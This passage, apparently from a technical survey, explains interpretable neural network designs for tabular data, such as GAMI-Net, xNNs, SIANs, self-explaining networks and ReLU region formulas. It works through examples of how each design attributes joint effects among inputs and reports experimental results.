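*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) proposed a network that by default considers at most 20 pairs of inputs and keeps only the useful ones. It adds three restrictions to the additive form: sparsity, heredity and marginal clarity. This is the design with pairs that Sudjianto and Zhang rated three and a half stars.

To keep the model sparse, GAMI-Net ranks the trained curves by importance, measured as the variance of each curve's output over the data. Starting from a model that contains only a constant, it adds the curves in that order and checks the error on validation data after each addition. The error normally falls at first, and may rise if further curves only fit noise. GAMI-Net keeps the smallest number of curves that brings the error within 1% of its lowest value. It later prunes the pairs in the same way.

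Heredity means that a pair can enter the model only if at least one of its two inputs already has a curve there. If 6 of 100 inputs keep their curves, this rule reduces the number of candidate pairs from 4,950 to 579. A stricter version requires both inputs to have curves.

Heredity may exclude a pair of inputs that matter together because neither matters on average. This happens in f if both inputs average −1. The slopes 1 + m₂ and 1 + m₁ are then zero, so both curves are flat, and heredity excludes the only term that affects the outcome. Yang and colleagues found no sign of this problem on one artificial and two real data sets, where removing the restriction left the test errors practically the same.

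Marginal clarity discourages a pair's function from repeating the curve of one of its inputs. For a curve h₁ and a pair function f₁₂, training computes

Ω = | average of h₁(x₁) × f₁₂(x₁, x₂) over the data |

and adds a multiple of it, λΩ, to the prediction error. Both functions average zero, so Ω is the size of their covariance and is zero when they are uncorrelated. If f₁₂ contained half of h₁ plus something unrelated, Ω would be half the variance of h₁, and training could reduce it by moving that half into the curve. The penalty doesn't rule out every overlap, because f₁₂ could still contain a different function of x₁ that happens to be uncorrelated with h₁.

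Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on data from a bank that wanted to predict which clients would open a term deposit. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the total overlap between the model's curves and its pairs from 1.51 to 0.03 and left the AUC at 0.933. Raising it to 1 reduced the overlap to 0.0015, but the AUC fell to 0.919. An EBM, which has no such penalty, had an overlap of 1.02 and an AUC of 0.932.

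GAMI-Net trains in three stages. The first trains all the curves together and prunes them. The second ranks the pairs that satisfy the heredity constraint. For each pair, it fits very small decision trees, using only those two inputs, to the errors remaining after the curves are fitted. The pairs whose trees reduce these errors most rank highest. EBMs choose their pairs with the same ranking method, called FAST. GAMI-Net then gives each of the top 20 pairs a subnetwork, trains these subnetworks together while keeping the curves fixed, and prunes them.

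The third stage briefly retrains everything left after pruning, with the clarity penalty still applied. Regression Networks have no such stage. Yang and colleagues added it because pruning can bias the remaining parts, and because pairs trained while the curves are fixed may predict less well than they could.

The test of GAMI-Net's selection procedure used generated data with 100 inputs, of which only six affected the outcome: two separately and four in two pairs. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 kept every model's typical error at 1 or above. With 10,000 rows, GAMI-Net found the right six curves and two pairs, and its error was 1.04. An EBM kept all 100 curves and 20 pairs and had an error of 1.80. A dense network had an error of 2.62. The selection procedure did well, but the test suited GAMI-Net because the formula contained no effects involving more than two inputs.

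On the bicycle data, GAMI-Net kept 9 of 12 curves and all 20 pairs that the limit allowed, so more pairs might have been useful. Its error was 53.7 rentals, compared with 43.4 for a dense network.

### Choosing the pairs during training

A ranking based on small trees may miss pairs that a network could have used. Chang and colleagues avoid a separate ranking in NODE-GA²M, the version of their model that includes pairs. Each of its soft trees starts with two weighted mixtures of all the inputs. The same training that adjusts the model's other weights narrows each mixture to a single input, as in Kishimoto and colleagues' selection of curves, so each tree ends up using at most two inputs.

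The trees form layers, and later trees can use the output of earlier ones. A tree for age and income could therefore receive information about a third input, such as region, from another tree. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues put gates between the trees, which eventually pass a tree's output only to trees that have learned to use the same pair. Adding up the outputs of all the trees for a pair gives its surface, and a last step moves any part that depends on only one input into that input's curve.

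On the particle-collision data, NODE-GA²M had an error rate of 25.7%, compared with 29.7% for the single-input version of the same model. An EBM with pairs had 27.7%, and the unrestricted network of soft trees had 21.0%. Adding pairs to the single-input version therefore closed a little less than half of the gap between it and the unrestricted network. Chang and colleagues suspect that larger groups of inputs account for the rest.

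Kishimoto and colleagues also choose pairs this way for NAMs and neural basis models. With 500 inputs, a NAM limited to 500 curves and 500 pairs has 7.5 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as it would have with all the pairs.

They tried this on small pictures of clothing. Each of the 784 pixels was an input, which gives 306,936 possible pairs. Adding 500 of these pairs to a NAM with 500 curves raised its accuracy from 86.0% to 89.5%, while a dense network reached 91.0%. But on a data set with 2,000 inputs, adding pairs made almost no difference. Kishimoto and colleagues say the advantages of their method fade with fewer than 100 inputs.

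A model with 500 curves and 500 surfaces is only partly readable. Anyone can look up the exact contribution of a given pair of pixels, but nobody will study 1,000 plots, and the joint effect of two pixels means little to a person. GAMI-Net allows at most 20 pairs, which reduces accuracy somewhat but keeps the model small enough for a person to examine in full.

### Copying the interactions of an unrestricted model

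A dense network can find joint effects among any number of inputs without anyone specifying them in advance. Enouen and Liu therefore train a dense network first and measure which groups of inputs interact in it. They then select groups and train a new additive model, called a sparse interaction additive network (SIAN), with a subnetwork for each selected group.

For a smooth function, one can detect an interaction between x₁ and x₂ by checking whether the slope with respect to x₁ changes as x₂ changes. This slope changes at a constant rate of 1 in f but doesn't change in x₁ + x₂. A network of ReLU units consists of many linear pieces, each with constant slopes, so the calculation can't detect interactions there. Enouen and Liu therefore adapt Archipelago, a method that can measure interactions in any trained model.

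Thirty inputs form more than a billion possible groups, far too many to measure. The search measures single inputs, then pairs, then triples, up to groups of five. It measures a larger group only if enough of its subsets (half, in the experiments) have shown an effect above a threshold. This is a form of heredity for groups of any size.

Enouen and Liu trained versions with different limits on group size. The first five rows of this table give mean squared errors (lower is better), and the last row gives the AUC (higher is better).

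| Data set | Curves only | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to groups of five | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of appliances | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Release year of songs | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
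| Particle collisions (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

In five of the six rows, adding pairs to the curves improves predictions the most, and larger groups add little. For appliances, the curves alone predict best, and the extra flexibility only helps the model fit noise. For songs and particle collisions, the dense network predicts better than even the model with groups of five. It probably did poorly on bicycle rentals because of how Enouen and Liu trained it, since Yang and colleagues' dense network clearly beat their model with pairs on the same data.

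The bicycle data also show that a model with a pair of inputs can be easy to read. A curve for temperature and a surface for the hour and type of day together explain 84% of the variance in rentals. The surface has peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and shows steady demand through the afternoon on other days. O'Neill and colleagues conjectured that interactions would seldom matter much more than the inputs by themselves. The surface explains more than half of the variance, but it includes the effect of the hour by itself, so this result doesn't show whether the conjecture is right.

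*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dense network with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on artificial tables. Its method, TabDistill, first gives TabPFN the data set. For each row, a post-hoc method called SPEX then masks different combinations of inputs, records how TabPFN's prediction changes, and fits a short formula to the changes. The formula shows which groups of up to three inputs jointly affect the prediction. TabDistill uses the groups found most often across the rows as terms in an EBM.

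Post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the model they describe, but here the harm would be limited. An error in SPEX's output could add a useless term to the EBM or leave out a useful one, but the contributions shown for the EBM would still be exactly the ones it adds up. The same is true of SIANs.

Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST and with RuleFit, which takes its interactions from decision rules, on 79 data sets. They ranked nine methods, seven of them variants of their own method, and allowed each between one and eight interactions. For predicting quantities, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5, FAST 4.6 and RuleFit 5.2. The choice of method mattered most when the model could have only one interaction, with ranks of 1.8, 3.6 and 6.7, in the same order. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.2, 4.9 and 4.7.

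Ranks don't measure how much better the predictions were. The test was also limited to data sets with fewer than 10 inputs, and so at most 36 pairs, where a clever search is least needed. And FAST can select only pairs, so some of TabDistill's advantage may come from being able to use triples. For instance, in data on 1,538 used Fiat 500s, TabDistill found that the effect of location on price differed between sport and other models, which involves latitude, longitude and model type together.

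Jia and colleagues also tested whether the methods select the same interactions from less data. With 400 samples instead of 500, TabDistill chose 75% of the same eight interactions, FAST 60% and RuleFit 51%. An interaction's presence in the finished model is therefore weak evidence that it matters in the real world, since the method might have selected a different one from a slightly different sample. TabDistill can also pass on any spurious interactions that TabPFN has learned, and examining the predictions takes a lot of computation on large data sets.

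## Combining inputs into a small number of learned features

Each part of a NAM or GAMI-Net depends on one input or one pair of inputs. The explainable neural network (xNN) of Vaughan and colleagues can combine any number of inputs into learned features, as long as there are few features and a person can describe each one. These features are usually projections, or weighted sums, such as 0.7 times the temperature minus 0.7 times the wind speed. A function of one weighted sum of five inputs can be plotted as a curve, so Sudjianto and Zhang present projection as a way to handle joint effects that are too complicated to plot directly.

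### Additive index models

Statisticians had used this idea long before xNNs, in what they call additive index models:

prediction = g₁(β₁·x) + g₂(β₂·x) + … + g_K(β_K·x)

Each β·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each g is a smooth curve estimated from the data. Friedman and Stuetzle (1980), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, fitted such models one term at a time. They searched for the weighted sum that explains the most variance in the outcome when passed through a smooth curve, subtracted that curve, and repeated the search on what was left. In their examples, they stopped when the next term would have explained less than a tenth of the remaining variance.

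One example used 213 measurements of airborne particles in San Jose and five weather variables. The first feature was roughly temperature minus wind speed, both on standardized scales. Pollution was about constant at low values of this feature and rose linearly at high values. Learned features work well here because "hot and still" is easy to understand and describes the weather better than separate curves for temperature and wind speed would. But the procedure chooses weights only to fit the data, so it won't always find a feature that is this easy to describe. Friedman and Stuetzle noted that models restricted to single inputs are often easier to interpret.

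Vaughan and colleagues cite a 1984 result by Diaconis and Shahshahani that an additive index model with enough terms can approximate any function as closely as one likes, which a NAM can't. But the number of terms needed may be very large. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019) point out in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* that if every g is the same fixed function, the formula is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. The model is therefore readable only if it has few terms.

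### The layers of an xNN

An xNN computes a slightly expanded version of the formula:

f(x) = μ + γ₁h₁(β₁·x) + γ₂h₂(β₂·x) + … + γ_K h_K(β_K·x)

The first layer, called the projection layer, has one unit for each feature. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, with no further transformation. Each sum goes to its own subnetwork, which computes the curve h. Two small hidden layers, of 12 and 6 units for example, are usually enough for a subnetwork. The last layer multiplies each subnetwork's output by its weight γ and adds the results to a constant μ. All the layers train together, so an xNN doesn't have to find its features one by one.

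To keep the model small, training minimizes the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which is a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. In the projection layer, this makes each feature use few inputs. In the last layer, it removes whole features, so a designer can provide more subnetworks than the problem needs.

### A product as the difference of two squares

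An xNN can represent a product with two features, as in the earlier rewriting of x₁x₂. The general formula is

xy = c(ax + by)² − c(ax − by)², where c = 1/(4ab)

In (ax + by)² − (ax − by)², the a²x² and b²y² terms cancel, leaving 4abxy. Friedman and Stuetzle's procedure found this form from 200 noisy examples of a product, without being given it. Its first feature was a sum of the two inputs with weights of 0.71 and 0.70, its second was a difference with similar weights, and both curves were parabolas.

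Vaughan and colleagues tested an xNN on data generated from

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² + noise

Six inputs varied independently between −1 and 1, and the sixth had no effect. Of the 20 available subnetworks, five remained active. One learned a straight line for x₁, two learned parabolas for x₂ and x₅, and the other two learned the parabolas that together make up x₃x₄. The mean squared error on new data was 0.0028, of which noise accounted for 0.0025.

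The formula f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ also needs only two features. With u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, it becomes

f = (u + ¼u²) − ¼v²

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the first curve contributes 11.25 and the second −0.25, for a total of 11. The first curve's contribution combines both main effects with part of the interaction.

A reader can still calculate the effect of changing x₁. Raising it from 2 to 3 moves u from 5 to 6, which raises the first curve from 11.25 to 15. It also moves v from −1 to 0, which raises the second curve from −0.25 to 0. The total change is 4, which matches the correct value of 1 + x₂. An xNN therefore gives the exact effect of changing an input in a particular case, but the reader has to follow that input through every curve it enters.

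### An influential input with a flat line

Vaughan and colleagues save the reader this work by adding a plot for each input, which they call its conditional effect. The plot sets all the other inputs to zero and adds up the curves:

effect of xⱼ = γ₁h₁(β₁ⱼxⱼ) + … + γ_K h_K(β_Kⱼxⱼ)

For a product, this formula gives a misleading result. When y = 0, the two squares become c(ax)² − c(ax)², which is zero for every x. The simulation's plots for x₃ and x₄ are therefore flat, as they would be for an irrelevant input such as x₆. Vaughan and colleagues say this is expected, because x₃ has no effect when x₄ is zero.

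But x₃ and x₄ matter a lot in the other cases. The formula implies that their product produces about a fifth of the variance due to the inputs, more than either squared term. When x₄ = 1, moving x₃ from −1 to 1 raises y by 1, as much as moving x₁ over its whole range. Averaging over the data instead of setting x₄ to zero would give the same flat line, because the average of x₄ is zero. Someone who looked only at these plots would conclude that x₃ could be dropped from the model. The feature weights do show that two features use x₃ and x₄, but the reader has to notice that these two features belong together.

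Chen, Vaughan and colleagues (2020) deal with this problem in *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* by training in two stages. The first stage fits a curve for each input, and the second fits xNNs to the remaining error. Friedman and Stuetzle had suggested the same order for separating additive effects from interactions. An AxNN then groups the second-stage features by the inputs they use and adds up the features in each group. The two parabolas for x₃ and x₄ would form one group, and one could plot their sum as a surface, much like GAMI-Net's function for a pair of inputs.

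To decide which inputs a feature uses, Chen and colleagues recommend ignoring weights below a threshold of about 0.15 to 0.3, but the model still uses those weights in its predictions. A surface labelled with two inputs may therefore depend slightly on a third. The model can also merge groups of inputs. In a test formula that contained 2x₄x₅x₆ and x₅x₆x₇, it combined the two terms into one joint effect of four inputs, which is too many to plot.

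AxNNs predict well. On particle-collision data, the better of two versions had an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.910 for a dense network and 0.913 for boosted trees. On mortgage data, both versions and the dense network had AUCs between 0.846 and 0.847.

### Describing the model and recovering the process

Vaughan and colleagues distinguish explainability from recoverability, their term for how well the description of a network matches the process that generated the data. They found both in the simulation with x₃x₄, but only explainability in their second simulation, y = exp(x₁) · sin(x₂) plus noise. The xNN approximated this function with one curve for −0.43x₁ + 0.33x₂ and another for 0.46x₁ + 0.34x₂. Its error was 0.0122, of which noise accounted for 0.01.

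These two curves describe the network completely, but they don't reveal that the data came from an exponential times a sine. The conditional effect of x₁ is flat here too, since sin(0) = 0, even though raising x₁ from −1 to 1 makes the sine wave more than seven times as tall. Vaughan and colleagues argue that failing to recover the process can even be desirable, because a simple approximation may be easier to understand than a complicated truth. This is reasonable if the aim is to check how a model makes predictions, but a simple approximation is less helpful for learning how the inputs really affect the outcome.

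They also propose using an xNN as a surrogate, a readable model that imitates another one. The xNN trains on the predictions of a dense network or a set of decision trees instead of on the real outcomes. One can then check how closely it matches the original model, which will give a prediction for any input. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) proves that querying a model in this way can be enough to recover its features. If the model is a sum of curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, an algorithm can find all the non-linear features to any desired accuracy with a manageable number of queries, provided that the features point in sufficiently different directions and the curves are not too steep.

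However, such a sum with few terms may not approximate a dense network closely. A surrogate's contributions describe the model it imitates only approximately, so using an xNN this way gives a post-hoc explanation. Vaughan and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy a surrogate loses and left this to future work.

### Forcing the features apart

Two xNNs could make the same perfect predictions using different learned features, and so explain those predictions differently. For example, the formula for xy works for any non-zero weights a and b. When x = 2 and y = 3, equal weights split the product of 6 into contributions of 6.25 and −0.25, while weights of 0.6 and 0.8 split it into 6.75 and −0.75.

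Yang and colleagues, who later designed GAMI-Net, consider the original xNN only partly explainable for reasons like this. In one of their tests, xNN represented a single sine curve with two similar features. Their enhanced version, ExNN, requires the features' weights to be orthogonal, which means that multiplying two features' weights input by input and adding the products must give zero. For the two features in the formula for xy, this sum is a² − b², so a and b must be equal in size, and only one way of splitting the product remains.

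More generally, Yang and colleagues prove that the features are identifiable if at most one curve is a straight line and no two parabolas have the same coefficient. This makes the description of a given function unique, but doesn't remove correlations in the data. For example, a feature that uses only age and one that uses only income are orthogonal, even if older people in the data earn more.

ExNN also penalizes curves that bend sharply, using the average square of their second derivative. It scales every curve to an average of zero and a variance of one, so the size of the number multiplying a curve indicates its importance. After training, it keeps the most important features, which together account for 95% or 99% of the total importance, and retrains their curves.

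The price of orthogonality is that a model with ten inputs can have at most ten features. The guarantee that enough terms will approximate any function therefore no longer applies. Yang and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy with six artificial formulas and ten correlated inputs. The noise had a variance of 1, so a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 1. These are the errors with 10,000 rows:

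| Formula | ExNN | Original xNN | Dense network | Penalized linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves of four orthogonal sums | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.023 | 2.600 |
| Curves of three nearly orthogonal sums | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.011 | 2.129 |
| Exponential function of two products | 1.003 | 1.009 | 1.012 | 1.361 |
| Power of a product times a square root | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.030 | 2.118 |
| Straight lines plus a ratio of sums | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.011 | 1.240 |
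| Sine of one sum times exponential of another | 1.027 | 1.003 | 1.012 | 1.287 |

ExNN did at least as well as the dense network on the first five formulas. On the last two, the original xNN came closer to the minimum, which suggests that the added constraints can reduce accuracy. In the last formula, the two sums share inputs and aren't orthogonal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality may be too restrictive and suggest requiring it only approximately. The differences are small, but all six formulas are mostly smooth and involve few inputs, which suits this kind of model.

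They also predicted which of about seven million loan applications LendingClub approved, using six inputs for each. The dense network was the most accurate and logistic regression the least, with ExNN in between. ExNN could combine inputs, but it learned roughly one curve for each. The applicant's risk score accounted for 45% of the total importance and length of employment for 22%. In this case the result was nearly a NAM, and its amounts belonged to the original inputs. Features that mix inputs are harder to interpret, and Sudjianto and Zhang gave ExNN three stars, half a star less than GAMI-Net.

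### Features described by rules

In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) let a dense network build features much more complicated than a weighted sum, then describe them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer in which few units are active at a time. Researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to language models to find units that each respond to one recognizable thing, and Elhadri and colleagues assume that this also works for tabular data.

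They first train a dense network in the normal way, then train the autoencoder to reproduce the activity of its last hidden layer. They then retrain the dense network's output layer to predict from these reproductions. The second half of the autoencoder and the output layer both only multiply and add, so a single set of weights can replace them. Each class's score is then a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features.

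To find out what a feature means, Elhadri and colleagues collect the training cases that activate it most strongly and use a separate program to search for a rule that picks them out. One feature learned from a data set about adults has the rule "female, aged 18 or under, and working at most 24 hours a week". The rules have about two conditions on average and never more than three.

Elhadri and colleagues measured accuracy on seven data sets with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. XNNTab was within 0.01 of an ordinary dense network on all seven. Boosted trees did better on six, with the largest gap on forest cover types (0.942 against 0.878). XNNTab beat logistic regression and a decision tree on six data sets and was 0.001 behind logistic regression on the other. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that it outperforms interpretable models, but they compared it with only these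 two fully interpretable models, and not with a NAM, an EBM or any other additive model with curves.

The model gives the exact contribution of each feature, but the rules describe the features only roughly. The rule about young women covers 24% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and the best rules listed for this data set cover 82%. The model also uses some features that have no rule. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and not always complete. The number of active features per prediction ranges from about 3 for spam emails to 115 for forest cover types.

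Even a rule that covered every case would not quantify the effects of the original inputs. Of the 15 rules that Elhadri and colleagues list for the data about adults, eight involve age, with cut-offs between 18.5 and 72. If an unmarried person with little education is 33 instead of 30, one rule, with a cut-off of 31.5, stops applying, while two others, with cut-offs of 34.5 and 37.5, still apply. But the model adds up activations rather than rules, and these activations come from a dense network and can change whether or not a rule applies. To find the effect of the three years, one would have to change the age, run the whole network again and compare the predictions, as with an unrestricted model.

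## Computing a separate coefficient for each input in each case

NAMs, GAMI-Net and xNNs all limit where inputs can meet. Another family of designs lets all the inputs mix in a dense network, as long as the network outputs the coefficients of a linear formula for the case at hand:

prediction = θ₀ + θ₁(x)·x₁ + θ₂(x)·x₂ + … + θₚ(x)·xₚ

Here x stands for all the inputs together, so every coefficient can depend on every input. The model multiplies each coefficient by its input and adds the products. The result looks like a linear regression made for one case, and each product looks like its input's contribution. But many sets of coefficients can give the same predictions, so these designs need a further rule to make the products meaningful.

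### A linear formula for one case

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) gave three reasons why people can interpret a linear regression: its inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient gives the positive or negative contribution of its input, and the contributions are added together in a way that keeps them separate. Their self-explaining network keeps this form but uses a dense network to compute the coefficients.

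For images, a small number of learned concepts replace the pixels as inputs. An autoencoder learns the concepts, and each one is illustrated by the training images that activate it most. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, one concept seems to stand for diagonal strokes, which are most common in sevens.

Richman and Wüthrich (*LocalGLMnet*, 2021) arrived at the same formula from generalized linear models, which are linear formulas followed by a link function. Their network outputs one coefficient for each input. A second path carries the inputs unchanged to the last step, where the model multiplies each input by its coefficient. They argue that a subnetwork in a NAM or an xNN can learn only from the inputs it receives, whereas their coefficients can reflect any interaction.

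This might be useful in insurance. Suppose an insurer predicts claims per year with a logarithmic link, and measures engine power in standard deviations from the average. The network might give power a coefficient of 0.30 for a driver aged 20 and 0.05 for a driver aged 50. If both cars are one standard deviation above average, power multiplies the expected number of claims by 1.35 for the younger driver and by 1.05 for the older one. A NAM would have to use the same factor for both.

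### Opposite contributions from identical predictions

The product f = x₁x₂ shows the difficulty. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the prediction should be 6. These are four possible sets of coefficients:

| Coefficients | Values at (2, 3) | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₂, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, x₁) | (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (½x₂, ½x₁) | (1.5, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
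| True slopes, (x₂, x₁) | (3, 2) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The first three rows give the right prediction for every case but completely different accounts of which input is responsible, so an exact sum doesn't determine the contributions. The last row has the right slopes but predicts twice the correct amount.

Even a function without interactions has this problem. Adding x₂ to the coefficient of x₁ and subtracting x₁ from the coefficient of x₂ never changes a prediction, because this adds x₁x₂ to one contribution and subtracts it from the other. The function x₁ + x₂ could have the coefficients 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₁. At (2, 3), the contributions would then be 8 and −3 instead of 2 and 3. A NAM can't produce these contributions, because its contribution for x₁ depends on x₁ alone.

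Training to minimize prediction error can't distinguish between such sets of coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network.

Richman and Wüthrich add no constraint of this kind, so a coefficient can differ from the true slope even very close to a given case. They argue that the model behaves like a linear formula there, because coefficients that vary smoothly are nearly constant. But the prediction also changes very little there, so even small changes in the coefficients matter. If the model computes x² as x times x, its coefficient at x = 3 is 3. Moving to 3.01 raises the prediction by 0.0601, while a constant coefficient of 3 implies a rise of 0.03. The coefficient is half the true slope, and looking at a smaller neighbourhood doesn't make them equal.

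They also use the coefficients to identify irrelevant inputs and interactions. This works only if training hasn't introduced terms that cancel. A model that always predicts zero could have the coefficients x₂ for x₁ and −x₁ for x₂, which would suggest two influential inputs and an interaction between them. Such terms don't improve accuracy, so training may keep them small, but the formula allows them.

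### Penalizing coefficients that differ from the slopes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the coefficients to behave like those of a linear model around each case. When the model uses the original inputs, training adds this penalty to the prediction error:

λ · ‖ slopes of f at x − θ(x) ‖

The bars denote the length of the difference, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is zero throughout a neighbourhood, each coefficient is the rate at which the prediction changes with its input. If the model uses concepts, the penalty converts the slopes accordingly.

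With a fixed intercept, the penalty can't be zero for x₁x₂, because using the slopes as coefficients at (2, 3) would give a sum of 12 instead of 6. The penalty's length at that point is 2 for the coefficients (3, 0), 3 for (0, 2) and 1.80 for (1.5, 1). Among coefficients that give the right prediction, the smallest length is about 1.66, for (2.08, 0.62), which makes the contributions 4.15 and 1.85.

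So the penalty singles out one answer, but neither coefficient is the true slope. The answer also depends on the units. If x₁ is measured in units a tenth the size, so that its value is 20 instead of 2, the same calculation gives contributions of 0.13 and 5.87. A strong penalty may also reduce accuracy while bringing the coefficients closer to the slopes. Both requirements can be met exactly only for functions in which multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

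In the experiments, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. The network identified 99.11% of handwritten digits correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with the penalty at its strongest. On data about criminal defendants, a self-explaining network with default settings was correct 82.02% of the time, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also measured stability by searching near each case for the change in the inputs that altered the explanation most, relative to the size of the change. Their explanations were much more stable than those from LIME and the other post-hoc methods they tried. For one image of a digit, adding noise changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the contributions are right. For example, the coefficients (x₂, 0) for the product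 x₁x₂ also change smoothly, but they attribute none of it to x₂.

Another test removed inputs by setting their coefficients to zero and compared the drop in the predicted probability with the importance the model had assigned to those inputs. The design partly guarantees that the two agree, because removing a term subtracts exactly that term from the sum. Changing the input itself would also change the other coefficients.

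For the same reason, these models are harder to edit than a NAM. Agarwal and colleagues could remove race from their model's predictions by setting the curve for race to zero. In a self-explaining network, race can still influence the coefficients of age, prior offences and the other inputs even if its own coefficient is set to zero.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that generate a linear model for each case, and adds a penalty intended to make that model faithful to the network's local behaviour. It reports that the penalty corrects flaws in the explanations and improves predictions. It also notes that local changes are hard to measure reliably when there are many inputs, because the data are sparse.

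### One formula for each region of a ReLU network

A dense network of ReLU units already contains linear formulas, without any special output. Consider

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A unit is on when the amount in its brackets is positive. The formula simplifies to y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 when both units are on, and to y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 when only the first is on. In deeper networks too, each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a region of the input space, and the network is exactly linear within that region.

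Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the general formula and a toolkit, Aletheia, that extracts the coefficients from a trained network. These coefficients are the true slopes, and cancelling terms can't change them. For a network that approximates x₁x₂, the formula around (2, 3) might be

3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6

The intercept of −6 corrects the double counting, but it contains part of the joint effect and changes from region to region. Setting both inputs to zero in this formula gives −6, while the network would predict about 0, because (0, 0) lies in another region with a different formula. The formula therefore gives exact contributions only relative to a baseline in the same region.

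These regions can be tiny. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 units on data from about 7,900 credit applicants. The network had 7,423 formulas, and 98.2% of the regions contained either a single case or only one outcome. Each formula is exact, but hardly any applies to more than a few applicants, so together they give no usable picture of the model.

Aletheia can merge neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and fit a new linear formula to each merged region. On the credit data, this left one or two formulas in most runs and raised the average AUC from 0.800 to 0.805, so a logistic regression would have been enough. But on artificial data in which two classes form concentric circles, merging to about nine regions reduced the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

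In a case study on home loans that used 55 inputs, merging reduced 62 regions to three and raised the AUC on test data from 0.832 to 0.839. The resulting three groups of borrowers made sense to the researchers. For 85% of the borrowers, the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value mattered most. In a second group, where most borrowers defaulted, the most important input was whether they were already behind on their payments. In the third, where few defaulted, it was whether the loan dated from before the financial crisis.

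The merged formulas describe a new model and no longer explain the original network's predictions exactly. Sudjianto and Zhang instead limit the number of regions during training by penalizing weights. On data with concentric circles, this left just over ten non-trivial formulas, compared with 530 in the unpruned network that Sudjianto and colleagues examined.

### Dividing joint effects inside the layers

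A network can also determine each input's contribution with a built-in rule for dividing joint effects. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) uses Shapley values, which average what an input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could be introduced. Each input has a fixed reference value until it is introduced.

When the prediction is x₁x₂ and the inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, with reference values of zero, changing x₁ from its reference value to 2 adds nothing if it is changed before x₂ and adds 6 if it is changed after. The average, 3, is x₁'s contribution, and x₂'s contribution is also 3. With reference values of 1, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3, which add up to the difference between the prediction of 6 and the reference prediction of 1. Once someone has chosen the reference values, the rule gives each input a single contribution.

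Exact Shapley values require evaluating a function for every combination of inputs, which is 16 evaluations for four inputs and more than a billion for 30. Wang and colleagues avoid this by building the network from small modules that usually receive two to four inputs each. A module computes a function of its inputs and immediately divides the result among them.

The shallow version adds up the modules' outputs, and Wang and colleagues prove that the totals are the exact Shapley values of the whole model. It is in effect an additive model with functions of small groups of inputs, plus a rule for dividing each group's contribution among its inputs. The deep version feeds the divided amounts into further layers, which lets it represent more complicated interactions. For this version, Wang and colleagues prove only that the contributions add up to the prediction and that an input at its reference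 value contributes zero, and the contributions aren't necessarily the Shapley values of the whole network.

Because the contributions are part of the network, training can also penalize them directly, for example to base each prediction on fewer inputs. Wang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of other deep models.

### Coefficients for pixels and words

*B-cos Networks* (2022) applies case-specific coefficients to images by changing the network's units. An ordinary unit's weighted sum equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit raises the cosine to the power B and keeps its sign. When B = 2 and the angle is 60 degrees, the cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the output is half that of an ordinary unit.

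One can also describe this as a weighted sum whose weights shrink when they don't match the input. *COMIX* (2025) explains that all the layers then collapse into a single linear map for each image, so every pixel has its own coefficient. Training also tends to make the weights match patterns in the images, because poorly matched weights produce weak outputs. In tests on small photographs, *B-cos Networks* found that the weights matched the inputs much more closely as B rose from 1 to 2.5.

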